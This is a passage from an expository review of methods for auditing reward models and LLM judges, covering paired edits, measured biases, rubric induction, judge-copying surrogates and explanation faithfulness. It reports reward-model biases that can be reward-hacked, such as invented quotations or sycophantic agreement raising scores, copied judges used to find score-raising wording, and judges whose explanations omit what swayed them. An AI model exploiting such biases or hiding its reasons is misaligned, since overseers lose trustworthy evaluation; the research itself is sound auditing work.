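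Another check is to edit the same text in both directions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had language models rewrite 120 research papers and then had other language models review them. Making a paper's contributions more prominent raised the average score by 0.192 points, but making them less prominent also raised it, by 0.049. Someone who had tried only the second edit might have concluded that reviewers prefer less prominent contributions. The difference between the two versions, 0.143 points, is a better estimate of the effect of prominence, because rewriting itself affected both scores.

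For a few attributes, the auditor doesn't need a rewriter. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models with sentence templates in which only the pronoun changes, using 240 pairs for each comparison. This avoids unintended edits, such as a rewriter fixing typos. But the method doesn't work for attributes like helpfulness, which swapping a single word can't change.

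Ghazaryan and Dönmez also warn against comparing raw score differences between reward models, because each model has its own scale. A 2-point gap might be large for one model and trivial for another. The share of pairs in which one version outscores the other is easier to compare.

### Five reward models, several biases

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how often five public reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, and how this accuracy changed when they altered something other than correctness. Four were recent and ranked near the top of a standard leaderboard. The fifth, from 2023, was built on DeBERTa, an older language model.

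To test the effect of length, the researchers had a small Llama model try each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 100 times. They picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, then told the same model to make the correct one at least two to three times longer while keeping the answer. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the long correct ones 477. A reward model that rewarded only correctness would do equally well with the short and the long correct solutions.

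| Reward model | Accuracy with short correct solutions | Accuracy with long correct solutions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it strongly favoured longer solutions. The four newer reward models favoured shorter ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this selection overcorrected.

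The experiment used only one rewrite, so it can't fully separate the effect of length from that of the Llama model's other changes. The model was told to add explanation and context, and its rewrite could also include repetition or mistakes. The safest conclusion is that the newer reward models penalise this kind of padding in maths solutions.

A simple correlation would have suggested the reverse. On a general benchmark for reward models, the four newer models' scores rose with answer length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This may be because longer answers on that benchmark are better or because these models treat length differently outside maths, and the correlation cannot distinguish the two explanations.

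To test uncertainty, the researchers used a fixed phrase instead of a rewriter, comparing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" on questions from four datasets. Adding the hedge to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The reward models usually penalised the hedge on wrong answers too, where some doubt would have been appropriate. On one dataset, however, AllenAI's reward model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6 percent of the time. The evidence for a causal effect is stronger here than for length, because the added words were always the same, but it applies to only one way of expressing doubt.

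The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affected accuracy. When the researchers moved the correct answer between positions A, B, C and D, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa on maths questions but only 0.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B on a test of general knowledge. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other models tended to favour the first option over the last.

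In a further test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer to questions that the reward models had previously got right. The models then favoured agreeing with the user between 24 and 63 percent of the time.

Fein and colleagues also report that reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. They calculated the probability that each of ten language models assigned to 4,800 responses. A response counted as typical of one model if that model assigned it a higher probability than the others did. The correlation between typicality and reward was weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, though it reached 0.37 for one pair of models. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

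This last result did not come from paired edits, so confounding could explain it. Text typical of that Qwen model might be clearer or more complete. Testing directly for a style bias would require rewriting the same answers in different models' styles without changing their content.

### Scores or internals?

Most of these measurements required only scores, so an outsider who could submit their own prompts and responses could repeat the tests of length, uncertainty, position and agreement without seeing the reward model's weights. The style analysis also required word probabilities from the ten language models, but nothing from inside the reward models.

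Fein and colleagues needed access to the reward models' internals to try to remove the biases. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score, for long and short versions of the same solutions. They averaged the activations for each version, took the difference as a direction associated with length, and subtracted that component from the activations before the model computed its score. For AllenAI's reward model, accuracy with long correct solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent, while accuracy with short ones hardly changed. The same technique mostly removed the penalty for uncertainty. It did not work well for agreement with the user, because it also made the models less likely to reward agreement when the user was right.

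### Effect sizes for the attributes on the list

Paired edits can detect that an attribute affects the score and measure by how much, which are the first two levels of reconstruction. They do not by themselves predict the score of a new response. Knowing the separate effects of hedging and length would not be enough to predict even their combined effect, since a hedge might lower the score a lot in a short answer and barely at all in a long one.

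The measured effect also depends on the texts used to measure it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a reward model's measured reliance on an attribute can change once a chatbot trained with it starts producing different responses. They trained a small language model using Skywork-Llama-8B's scores, with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter as intended, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had stayed at their original levels. Measuring only the effect of length would have given no reason to expect these side effects.

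The main limitation of a paired edit is that it tests only an attribute somebody has already thought of. Reber and colleagues chose attributes such as length and sentiment, and Fein and colleagues mostly started from biases that other researchers had reported. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *RewardExplainer* that a list drawn up in advance can be too coarse or miss a preference entirely, so some researchers now have language models propose the attributes to test.

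## Can probing find criteria nobody suspected?

The simplest way to search without a hypothesis is to try every possible answer. This is hopeless for essays, but Christian and colleagues did it for one-word answers. They had each of the ten reward models score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to their question about the greatest thing ever. A vocabulary is a model's fixed list of tokens, the pieces of text it reads, which include words, parts of words, emoji and scraps of code. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

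Two of the reward models came from the same developer but ranked the tokens very differently. The one built on Gemma put versions of "love" at the top, along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. An auditor working from a list of suspected biases would probably not have tested "sonder". The model built on Llama put "freedom" ahead of "love" and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The lowest-ranked tokens were slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code such as ".assertFalse" in the Llama-based one.

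The researchers then changed "greatest" to "best", which made little difference. Changing it to "worst" did not reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly for both "greatest" and "worst", and a few, including "sonder" and "depends", scored well for both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, and the effect remained significant in five of the ten models for "greatest" and in eight for "worst". Nobody asks human raters to prefer common words, so Christian and colleagues suspect that this preference comes from the language models the evaluators were built on.

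The low scores for some identity groups also came from this search. "Blacks" was among the lowest-scoring answers for the Gemma-based model and "homosexuals" for the Llama-based one. The researchers compared such scores with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The site's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 topics, while its average rank across the reward models was 6,591st. The gap is very large, although the site's users are volunteers who don't represent any population.

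In a search of slightly longer answers, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring results for both the "greatest" and "worst" questions. If the reward model treated the group as something bad, the word should score well as an answer to "What is the worst thing ever?", so the low scores look more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all. Christian and colleagues think such words may turn up mostly in the rejected examples of training data meant to discourage harmful text, but they could not check this because developers document their training data poorly.

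Trying every possible answer quickly becomes impractical. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about 65 billion two-token answers, so for longer answers the researchers used an algorithm that swaps tokens using the model's internal gradients, which aren't visible with black-box access. For the Gemma-based model, the algorithm found that "LOVE" between the asterisks that mark bold text scored 9.0, compared with 4.6 for the plain word. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the version with asterisks 99 percent of the time. The best single word can therefore score far below the best answer. Even the one-word search takes up to 256,000 queries per question, which is easy on a downloaded model but a lot to send to someone else's service.

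### Values inherited from the base model

The difference between "love" and "freedom" was part of a pattern. Developers normally build a reward model by further training an existing language model, the base model, on human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examines the same ten reward models using 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative, and word lists from psychology. One list covers "agency", the pursuit of individual goals (success, skills), and another covers "communion", relationships with others (family, friends).

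On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but they appeared at the top of the rankings, where they matter most for training. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

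The base models themselves had the same leanings before anyone trained them to grade. The researchers showed this partly by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, training a language model to earn a reward raises the probability of high-reward answers by a predictable factor, so the calculation also works backwards:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

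Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities that the two language models assign to answer $y$ given prompt $x$, $\beta$ is a constant, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer. The result is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. The researchers gave more weight to tokens that at least one of the models was likely to produce, because otherwise junk tokens with tiny probabilities dominated the ranking. Among about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest reward for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. "Love" came second to last, just above a pair of asterisks. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried.

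They also trained their own reward models on the two bases, using identical settings and the same set of about 77,000 human preferences. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Further runs with different amounts of data showed that it took roughly 100,000 preferences to reduce the gap substantially. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences still differed strikingly. However, that team's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities, so it may have preserved the base model's leanings too.

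Part of a reward model's grading rule can therefore come from its base model rather than from the developer's instructions or the people who compared the responses. An outsider who knows the base model has a clue to this part even without access to the reward model. However, most of the evidence is about single words, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is little help in predicting how a reward model grades a page of legal advice.

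### Principles from observed choices

One-word answers can't reveal whether an evaluator favors flattery or step-by-step explanations. With longer answers, researchers can show a language model pairs of responses and which one the evaluator chose in each, and have it propose rules that would explain the choices.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed one of the first methods of this kind. In Constitutional AI, a training technique, a language model judges responses by a list of written principles called a constitution. The researchers start from the judgements and try to find the list:

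1. Give a language model one pair of responses and the choice between them, and ask for principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat for every pair.
2. Group the principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. Pick one principle at random from each group.
4. Have a language model apply each principle to all the pairs, and count how often it gives the right choice, the wrong choice, or no choice because it isn't relevant.
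5. Drop principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs, and keep the few with the most right choices minus wrong ones.

The researchers then give the finished list to an LLM judge and measure how many of the original choices it reproduces. They first tried this on artificial data with known rules. One set of 30 pairs followed three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Another followed rules that language models already tend to apply, such as preferring true answers to false ones, and a third reversed the choices in the second. The lists often closely matched the real rules, and they helped the judge reproduce both the arbitrary and the reversed choices. When the researchers left out the last two steps, which check the proposed principles, the judge did no better than chance on the reversed choices.

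These tests were easy, with only three rules per set and the same 30 pairs used to find and check the principles. For a harder test, the researchers took 648 pairs of chatbot responses that people had chosen between and reversed the choices. GPT-4o derived principles from half of the pairs and used them to judge the other half. It agreed with the reversed choices 61 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a judge without the principles. Reversing the choices made this a better test because an LLM judge's own preferences already match people's on most pairs. On the original choices, the principles didn't improve GPT-4o's agreement at all, so high agreement there would not have shown that they were right.

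Findeis and colleagues also used the first four steps to look for biases. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 more pairs. Some were familiar, such as a preference for numbered lists. Among the less familiar ones, choosing the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched 58 percent of the relevant choices in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, but only 41 percent in data from Chatbot Arena.

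The method works from existing choices, so it can show that a principle fits them but not that anyone applied it. Several different lists of principles may fit equally well.

### OpenAI's search for a rubric

The search for rubrics that Sodhi and colleagues published in March 2026 applied a similar idea to OpenAI's own reward models. Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), minimises the average gap between the reward model's verdicts and those of an LLM judge using the rubric:

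$$\min_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{RM}},\,p_{\rho})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the rubric. For each pair of responses, $p_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's probability that the first is better, and $p_{\rho}$ is the judge's probability when it uses the rubric. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are and is zero when they match. If the reward model gives the first response an 80 percent chance of being better, the divergence is 0.09 when the judge gives it 60 percent and 0.53 when the judge gives it 30 percent. The judge therefore has to match the reward model's confidence as well as its choice of winner.

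ARGO repeats four steps. A language model writes candidate rubrics. An LLM judge uses each rubric on a set of response pairs, and ARGO scores the rubric by how well the judge matches the reward model. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones. Finally, the system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the language model's prompt to reflect what worked.

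The researchers did this for two reward models, one that had learned from population A, who resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and one that had learned from population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The rubric for A ranked relevance and concrete products, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and described them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed apparent biases, including accepting the user's premise instead of questioning it and penalising a refusal to guess. The rubric for B favoured exact answers with few extras, refusals under 60 words, and no false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. Some of these differences may arise because the two populations saw different prompts and responses.

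The early rubrics for B had elaborate rules for capping a score when a response broke some condition. Later rubrics mostly dropped the caps and left the judge to combine the criteria, and the judge's agreement with the reward model on new pairs went up.

The agreement of about 76 percent mentioned earlier was for population A. Agreement was about 64 percent when the researchers trained ARGO on the users' original choices instead of the reward model's scores. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out inconsistencies between users, which gives the search a cleaner target. Some of the 76 percent is probably due to the judge's own preferences, as in the tests by Findeis and colleagues, since a capable judge would often pick the same response without a rubric.

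In another experiment, the researchers studied a reward model that compared the appearance of web pages. The rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken.

OpenAI employees did this work on the company's own reward models, and they already had suitable response pairs. The search used only the reward models' outputs, so an outsider with query access could in principle do the same. But nobody outside OpenAI has that access, so ARGO is better evidence of what black-box access would make possible than of what outsiders can do today.

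### Testing each proposal

A rubric can imitate an evaluator without naming what affects its scores. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found this gap in simpler systems that sort texts into categories. In its method, a language model proposes patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false, such as whether a text contains a certain word. The method found ten patterns that helped predict the correct label in a large collection of sentence pairs. The researchers then edited the patterns out and checked whether the predictions of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, changed as expected. Nine patterns passed for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, although both had learned from the same data. The researchers also found patterns in preference data for reward models but did not run the editing test there.

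In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built this kind of test into the search. They studied Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested for known biases. A language model was given responses with their scores and proposed attributes that the reward model might favour. Other models then wrote paired edits for each attribute. The researchers looked for attributes that raised the reward but made the response worse according to an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the most promising attributes, asked a language model for variations, and repeated the process.

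One search, on questions about the assistant's political opinions, began with spelling mistakes because one of the sampled responses contained a typo. Adding spelling mistakes lowered the reward by 0.40. Repeating words lowered it by 0.76, but adding extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. The search ended with triple spaces, which raised the reward by 0.41, although the judge preferred that version only 3 percent of the time. Further checks found the same effect on the reward for most, but not all, topics that called for conversational text.

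Another search, on questions about events that never happened, suggested that the reward model gave higher rewards to made-up quotations from officials. The search had found only this special case, and it was the researchers who suspected a broader bias and tested whether invented details in general raised the reward. They did, by about 2.5 points on average, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 93 percent preference for the invented version. The judge preferred that version only 16 percent of the time.

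The searches produced 17 candidate biases, and 10 passed a strict test on new prompts with three different rewriting models. This is good evidence that automated search can find real preferences nobody had listed, but weaker evidence about what the search missed. The 17 candidates came from only 7 of the 20 topics. When Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases in a reward model, the first step usually suggested the right attribute if some of the sampled responses had it and others didn't. It did much worse when nearly all or hardly any had it, so without that one typo, the search might never have found triple spaces.

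### Why half the explanations fail

He and colleagues used the results of such tests to train RewardExplainer, a model that explains a reward model's individual choices. Given a prompt, two responses and which one the reward model scored higher, it proposes "mechanisms" that could account for the difference. GPT-4o wrote the first training examples. The researchers then tested RewardExplainer's own proposals by adding the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. They trained the system to prefer proposals that passed both tests. Testing in both directions, like the opposite edits to research papers, guards against rewrites that raise the score whatever they change.

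For the final evaluation, the researchers took 300 new pairs and generated three mechanisms for each. These are the results for one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, with the best-performing version of RewardExplainer:

| Source of the explanations | Adding raised the reward | Removing lowered it | Both worked | Preference prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% |
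| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| RewardExplainer before training on test results | 45% | 42% | 32% | 74% |
| RewardExplainer | 65% | 59% | 48% | 92% |

If each edit moved the reward up or down at random, both edits would move it in the right direction about a quarter of the time. RewardExplainer did much better, but more than half of its explanations still failed, even though a change of any size in the right direction counted as a success. The best results for two other reward models were similar, at 41 and 45 percent.

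The 92 percent in the last column doesn't contradict this, because it measures something much easier. An LLM judge sees the two responses and one mechanism, and picks the response that fits the mechanism better. The pick counts as correct if the reward model scored that response higher. A mechanism can therefore pass if it describes a real difference between the responses and gets its direction right, even if that difference isn't the reason for the score.

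Suppose a reward model prefers one of two customer-service replies because it gives the correct refund policy, and only that reply opens with a greeting. "Opens with a greeting" then identifies the winner perfectly, even though deleting the greeting might not change the reward at all. RewardExplainer is also given the winning response before it proposes anything, so the 92 percent doesn't measure how well it predicts unseen grades, as a surrogate's agreement would.

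Some correct explanations may fail because the rewriter makes a bad edit. Two LLM judges rated a sample of the edits above 9 out of 10 on average, which suggests that bad edits are not the main problem, although one judge was the same model that made the edits. Bad edits can also make a wrong explanation pass the test. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", one proposed explanation was answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0. But that response had confusingly suggested that cattle have wings, so the new sentence made it clearer and more accurate as well as more direct.

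He and colleagues also tested whether the mechanisms could help repair a reward model. For RM-Mistral-7B, they looked at 50 pairs and kept mechanisms that passed both edits where the reward model disagreed with people. These reduced to six suspected biases, including restating the user's own details and adding a precise-sounding confidence range. They then trained the reward model further on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so most of the improvement would have come without knowing the biases.

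## If outsiders can copy an LLM judge, do they know its rubric?

An outsider copies an LLM judge by training a surrogate model on the judge's inputs, each paired with the grade the judge gave. If the judge scores from 1 to 10, the surrogate assigns a probability to each of the ten scores, and training raises the probability of the score the judge gave.

The outsider then measures agreement on new cases, because the surrogate could do well on the training examples just by memorising them. The bar for high agreement depends on how often the judge gives each score. If a judge gives half of all responses an 8, a program that always answers 8 matches the judge 50 percent of the time without learning anything.

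### Copying GPT-5.4 with 600 queries

In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied judges built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open models Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took questions from the public collections Alpaca and GPT4All and had a pool of 25 language models write the answers. The judges worked in three formats: a score from 1 to 10, a choice between two answers, and a ranking of three answers, with ties allowed in the last two. In the main tests, the surrogate models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

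The best results were 73.3 percent for scores, 87.0 percent for pairs and 71.6 percent for rankings, all with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. A predicted score counted as correct if it was within one point of the judge's score. The table compares these results with random guessing and with a 1.7-billion-parameter copy of GPT-5.4 made with 600 queries.

| What the surrogate had to predict | Random guessing | Best result | Copy of GPT-5.4 |
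|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 10% | 54.0% | 36–38% |
| Score within one point | 20–30% | 73.3% | 59–61% |
| Winner of a pair, or a tie | 33% | 87.0% | 77–78% |
| Exact order of three answers, with ties | 8% | 71.6% | 63% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline. If a judge rarely declares a tie, picking a winner at random gets nearly 50 percent of the pairs right. If it gives mostly 7s, 8s and 9s, always answering 8 would usually be within one point. Sun and colleagues don't report how common each score was, so we can't easily tell how much of the 73.3 percent required learning. The copy of GPT-5.4 was off by 1.6 to 1.8 points on average, which is a lot on a ten-point scale.

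As with ARGO, some of the agreement may come from the copying model's own preferences. Unrelated judges even make the same mistakes. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in many languages, found that when one of five judges got a comparison wrong, another also got it wrong 69 percent of the time. A better test of a surrogate would use only cases where the target judge disagrees with an ordinary one.

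More queries and larger surrogates both improved accuracy. With the smallest budget, 0.5 percent of the available questions, surrogates predicted about half of the scores to within one point and more than 70 percent of the pairs correctly. In a comparison of surrogate sizes, a 1.7-billion-parameter model predicted 34 to 40 percent of scores exactly and 77 to 78 percent of pairs correctly, while a 32-billion-parameter model reached 45 to 50 percent of scores and 86 to 91 percent of pairs. The method also worked on a reward model, UniRRM, where a small surrogate predicted 84 percent of pairs correctly.

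These experiments show that outsiders can predict many of a judge's grades cheaply, where the provider's terms allow it. They don't show that outsiders can discover a rubric, because Sun and colleagues wrote the rubric themselves. They told the judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and the surrogates worked from the same prompt. Someone copying a commercial judge with a secret rubric would have to start without that list. Even without it, a developer might be able to use a copy to find wording that raises scores without improving the content.

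### Agreement between grading formats

If a judge gives one answer an 8 and another a 6, it should also choose the first when it compares them directly. Sun and colleagues found that judges usually do. On average, the judges' scores agreed with their pairwise choices 88.7 percent of the time, and with their rankings at the same rate. Pairwise choices and rankings agreed 95.0 percent of the time. Agreement was lower for smaller, less capable judges.

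Sun and colleagues suggest that a capable judge applies much the same criterion in every format. Their surrogates provide some further evidence, because they learned to predict pairwise choices from winners that the researchers inferred from the judge's scores, without seeing any pairwise verdicts. On GPT4All, these surrogates predicted 78.3 percent of GPT-5.4's pairwise choices, compared with 75.3 percent for surrogates trained on pairwise verdicts using the same number of queries (600). On Alpaca, they predicted 77.1 percent, compared with 83.2 percent for those trained on pairwise verdicts.

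An auditor who has studied a judge's scores can therefore expect most of the findings to hold for its pairwise choices. But the agreement doesn't show what criterion the scores and choices share. A judge that rewarded only length would be just as consistent. The answers also came from models of very different ability, from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner.

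### Turning verdicts into rules

A surrogate is a second black box, with a billion or more parameters instead of a readable rule. Its owner can test it with any number of paired edits for free, but those edits measure what affects the surrogate's grades, and the small copy of GPT-5.4 gets more than a fifth of pairs wrong. An auditor would still have to check each finding on the real judge.

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, tried to extract readable rules directly. They studied judges that label requests as harmful or harmless. One judge had wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. Their method explains such a verdict in four steps:

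1. A language model suggests concepts that would support each label.
2. LIME, a standard tool that removes words to see how the verdict changes, finds the words that mattered. Here they were "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. A language model discards any concept that these words don't support.
4. The remaining concepts form a rule: harmful *because* of cutting off heads, *despite* the culinary context.

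The method then merges similar concepts from many verdicts into a short list of rules for the judge as a whole. Across seven datasets and two judges, the rules matched the judge's verdicts 57 to 98 percent of the time. Some of the highest figures came from datasets such as HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, so always predicting "harmful" would also score well. On XSTest, which mixes safe and unsafe requests, the rules matched one of the judges 74 percent of the time. People who saw the rules understood the judge only marginally better.

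Another approach is rubric induction, which infers written criteria from a judge's choices, as Inverse Constitutional AI and OpenAI's ARGO do. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) proposes criteria that explain a set of preferences, then condenses those criteria into a shorter list. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) learns a weighted collection of criteria from the preferences of a single judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The paper warns that the collection inherits the judge's biases. An auditor wants those biases included because they are part of the grading rule, though they are a drawback for someone who wants a better rubric.

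The improvements from induction can be small. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) started from a generic rubric and searched for better ones. Correct verdicts rose from 17 to 20 out of 26 on one benchmark and from 16 to 18 out of 24 on another. The researchers chose the best of several rubrics using those same cases, so part of the gain could be luck.

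Induction is hard partly because a single verdict contains so little information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rubric with one criterion for the final answer and another for the supporting reasoning. If one response beats another, an outsider can't tell which criterion was responsible. Separate yes-or-no verdicts for each criterion would show this, but many judges return only the total.

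Access to an evaluator's internals can make it much easier to recover its verdicts on individual criteria. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) studies a reward model that reasons in internal numbers instead of written text. A decoder recovered all of the model's verdicts on individual criteria 18.6 percent of the time when it saw only the material to be graded, and 94.0 percent of the time when it also saw those numbers. An outsider would usually see the final grade as well as the material, which should improve somewhat on the 18.6 percent.

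### Has anyone recovered a hidden rubric?

The most direct test would be to give a judge a secret rubric, let other researchers query it, and compare their reconstruction with the original. No published test of this kind seems to exist for a realistic LLM judge. Findeis and colleagues came close when they recovered rules such as "prefer cats to dogs", but they used only three simple rules at a time and worked from a fixed set of choices.

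*Autorubric* (2026) solves an easier version of the problem, using exam answers that teaching assistants had graded. The researchers knew the criteria and which ones each student had met, but not how many points each criterion was worth. They estimated the points with a regression:

$$\text{score}_i - \text{adjustment}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{student } i \text{ met criterion } j]$$

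Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and the adjustment is any manual change to the student's mark. On three of the four questions, the estimates clustered around 1 or 2 points per criterion, and the formula explained at least 98.5 percent of the variation in scores. On the fourth it explained only 54.2 percent, partly because 13 students had received full marks although they were recorded as meeting none of the criteria. The graders had apparently seen that the answer was correct and skipped the checklist. The weights are therefore easy to find if the criteria are known and the grader uses them, but an outsider studying an LLM judge may not be able to count on either condition.

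*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which tries to learn experts' criteria from their comments, scores reconstructed rubrics by recall and precision. Recall is how much of the original rubric the reconstruction covers, and precision is how little it adds. If the real criteria are correctness, courtesy and brevity, a reconstruction that lists correctness, courtesy and humour misses brevity and adds humour. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes another common approach, grading the same responses with both rubrics and checking whether the scores rise and fall together. A reconstruction with the wrong criteria could still pass this test.

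### Can the judge explain itself?

An outsider could also ask the judge for its reasons. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reasons are faithful, meaning that they mention what affected the verdict. The researchers showed six judges pairs of texts with invented labels, such as dates of 1950 for one text and 2025 for the other. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

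Swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first text by 30 percentage points on factual answers, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did by 71 points on creative writing. None of either judge's explanations mentioned the dates. Explanations from two open models sometimes did. For Gemma-3-27B, the share was 46 percent on factual answers and 0 percent on creative writing, and for Qwen3-235B it was 57 percent and 5 percent. Several of these judges were old by 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

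Misleading labels can also change a judge's explanation when its verdict stays the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) measured this using summaries with true, false or no labels saying whether a language model had written them. The explanations tended to shift towards whatever the label suggested. The shift was much smaller when the judge first had to write down its evidence for each criterion, then score and rank the summaries using only those notes. This procedure may make a judge's reasons more trustworthy, but it requires control over the prompt, which an outsider may not have.

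Scores for individual criteria can be misleading too. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that a judge's own criterion scores explained 74 percent of the variation in its overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B, even with a flexible formula that lets criteria interact. An outsider would therefore have learned very little about DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts from its criterion scores.

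A judge's explanations are therefore a good source of hypotheses. An outsider can test them with paired edits, just as they would test criteria suggested by another language model.

### The rubric and the model that reads it

Even the complete rubric may not determine which answer wins. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to "How can I get to campus?" One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. If the rubric rewards all four qualities without giving their weights, either answer could win. With weights of 0.35 for each of the first answer's qualities and 0.15 for each of the second's, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and swapping the weights reverses the result.

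The researchers then gave judges the results on five criteria, so they didn't have to read any responses. The instructions told the judges to declare a comparison undecided if each response was better on at least one criterion, and prohibited choosing the response that won on more criteria. Six open models without step-by-step reasoning still picked a winner in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 such conflicts. In 577 cases, the choice stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the responses, and every one of these choices went to the response that won on more criteria. Probing had therefore recovered a readable part of the grading rule, even though the instructions prohibited it.

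Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But when a rubric gives no rule for conflicts, they still have to decide how to weigh the criteria. In 29.8 percent of 400 conflicts involving ordinary text and such a rubric, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating how it had weighed them.

People also fill such gaps. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes three disputed answers in a Thai law exam that the exam's regulations didn't cover. One examiner chose a low band every time, two chose a high one, and three LLM judges chose one in between. The graders agreed about which legal citation was missing from the answer that the study examines most closely.

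Other experiments kept the meaning of the instructions fixed and changed something else. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that a low number could mean excellent, and converted the scores back afterwards. The reversal affected every judge to some degree. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) that switching models could change a judge's leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges did not reliably follow an official answer that contradicted what they had learned in training.

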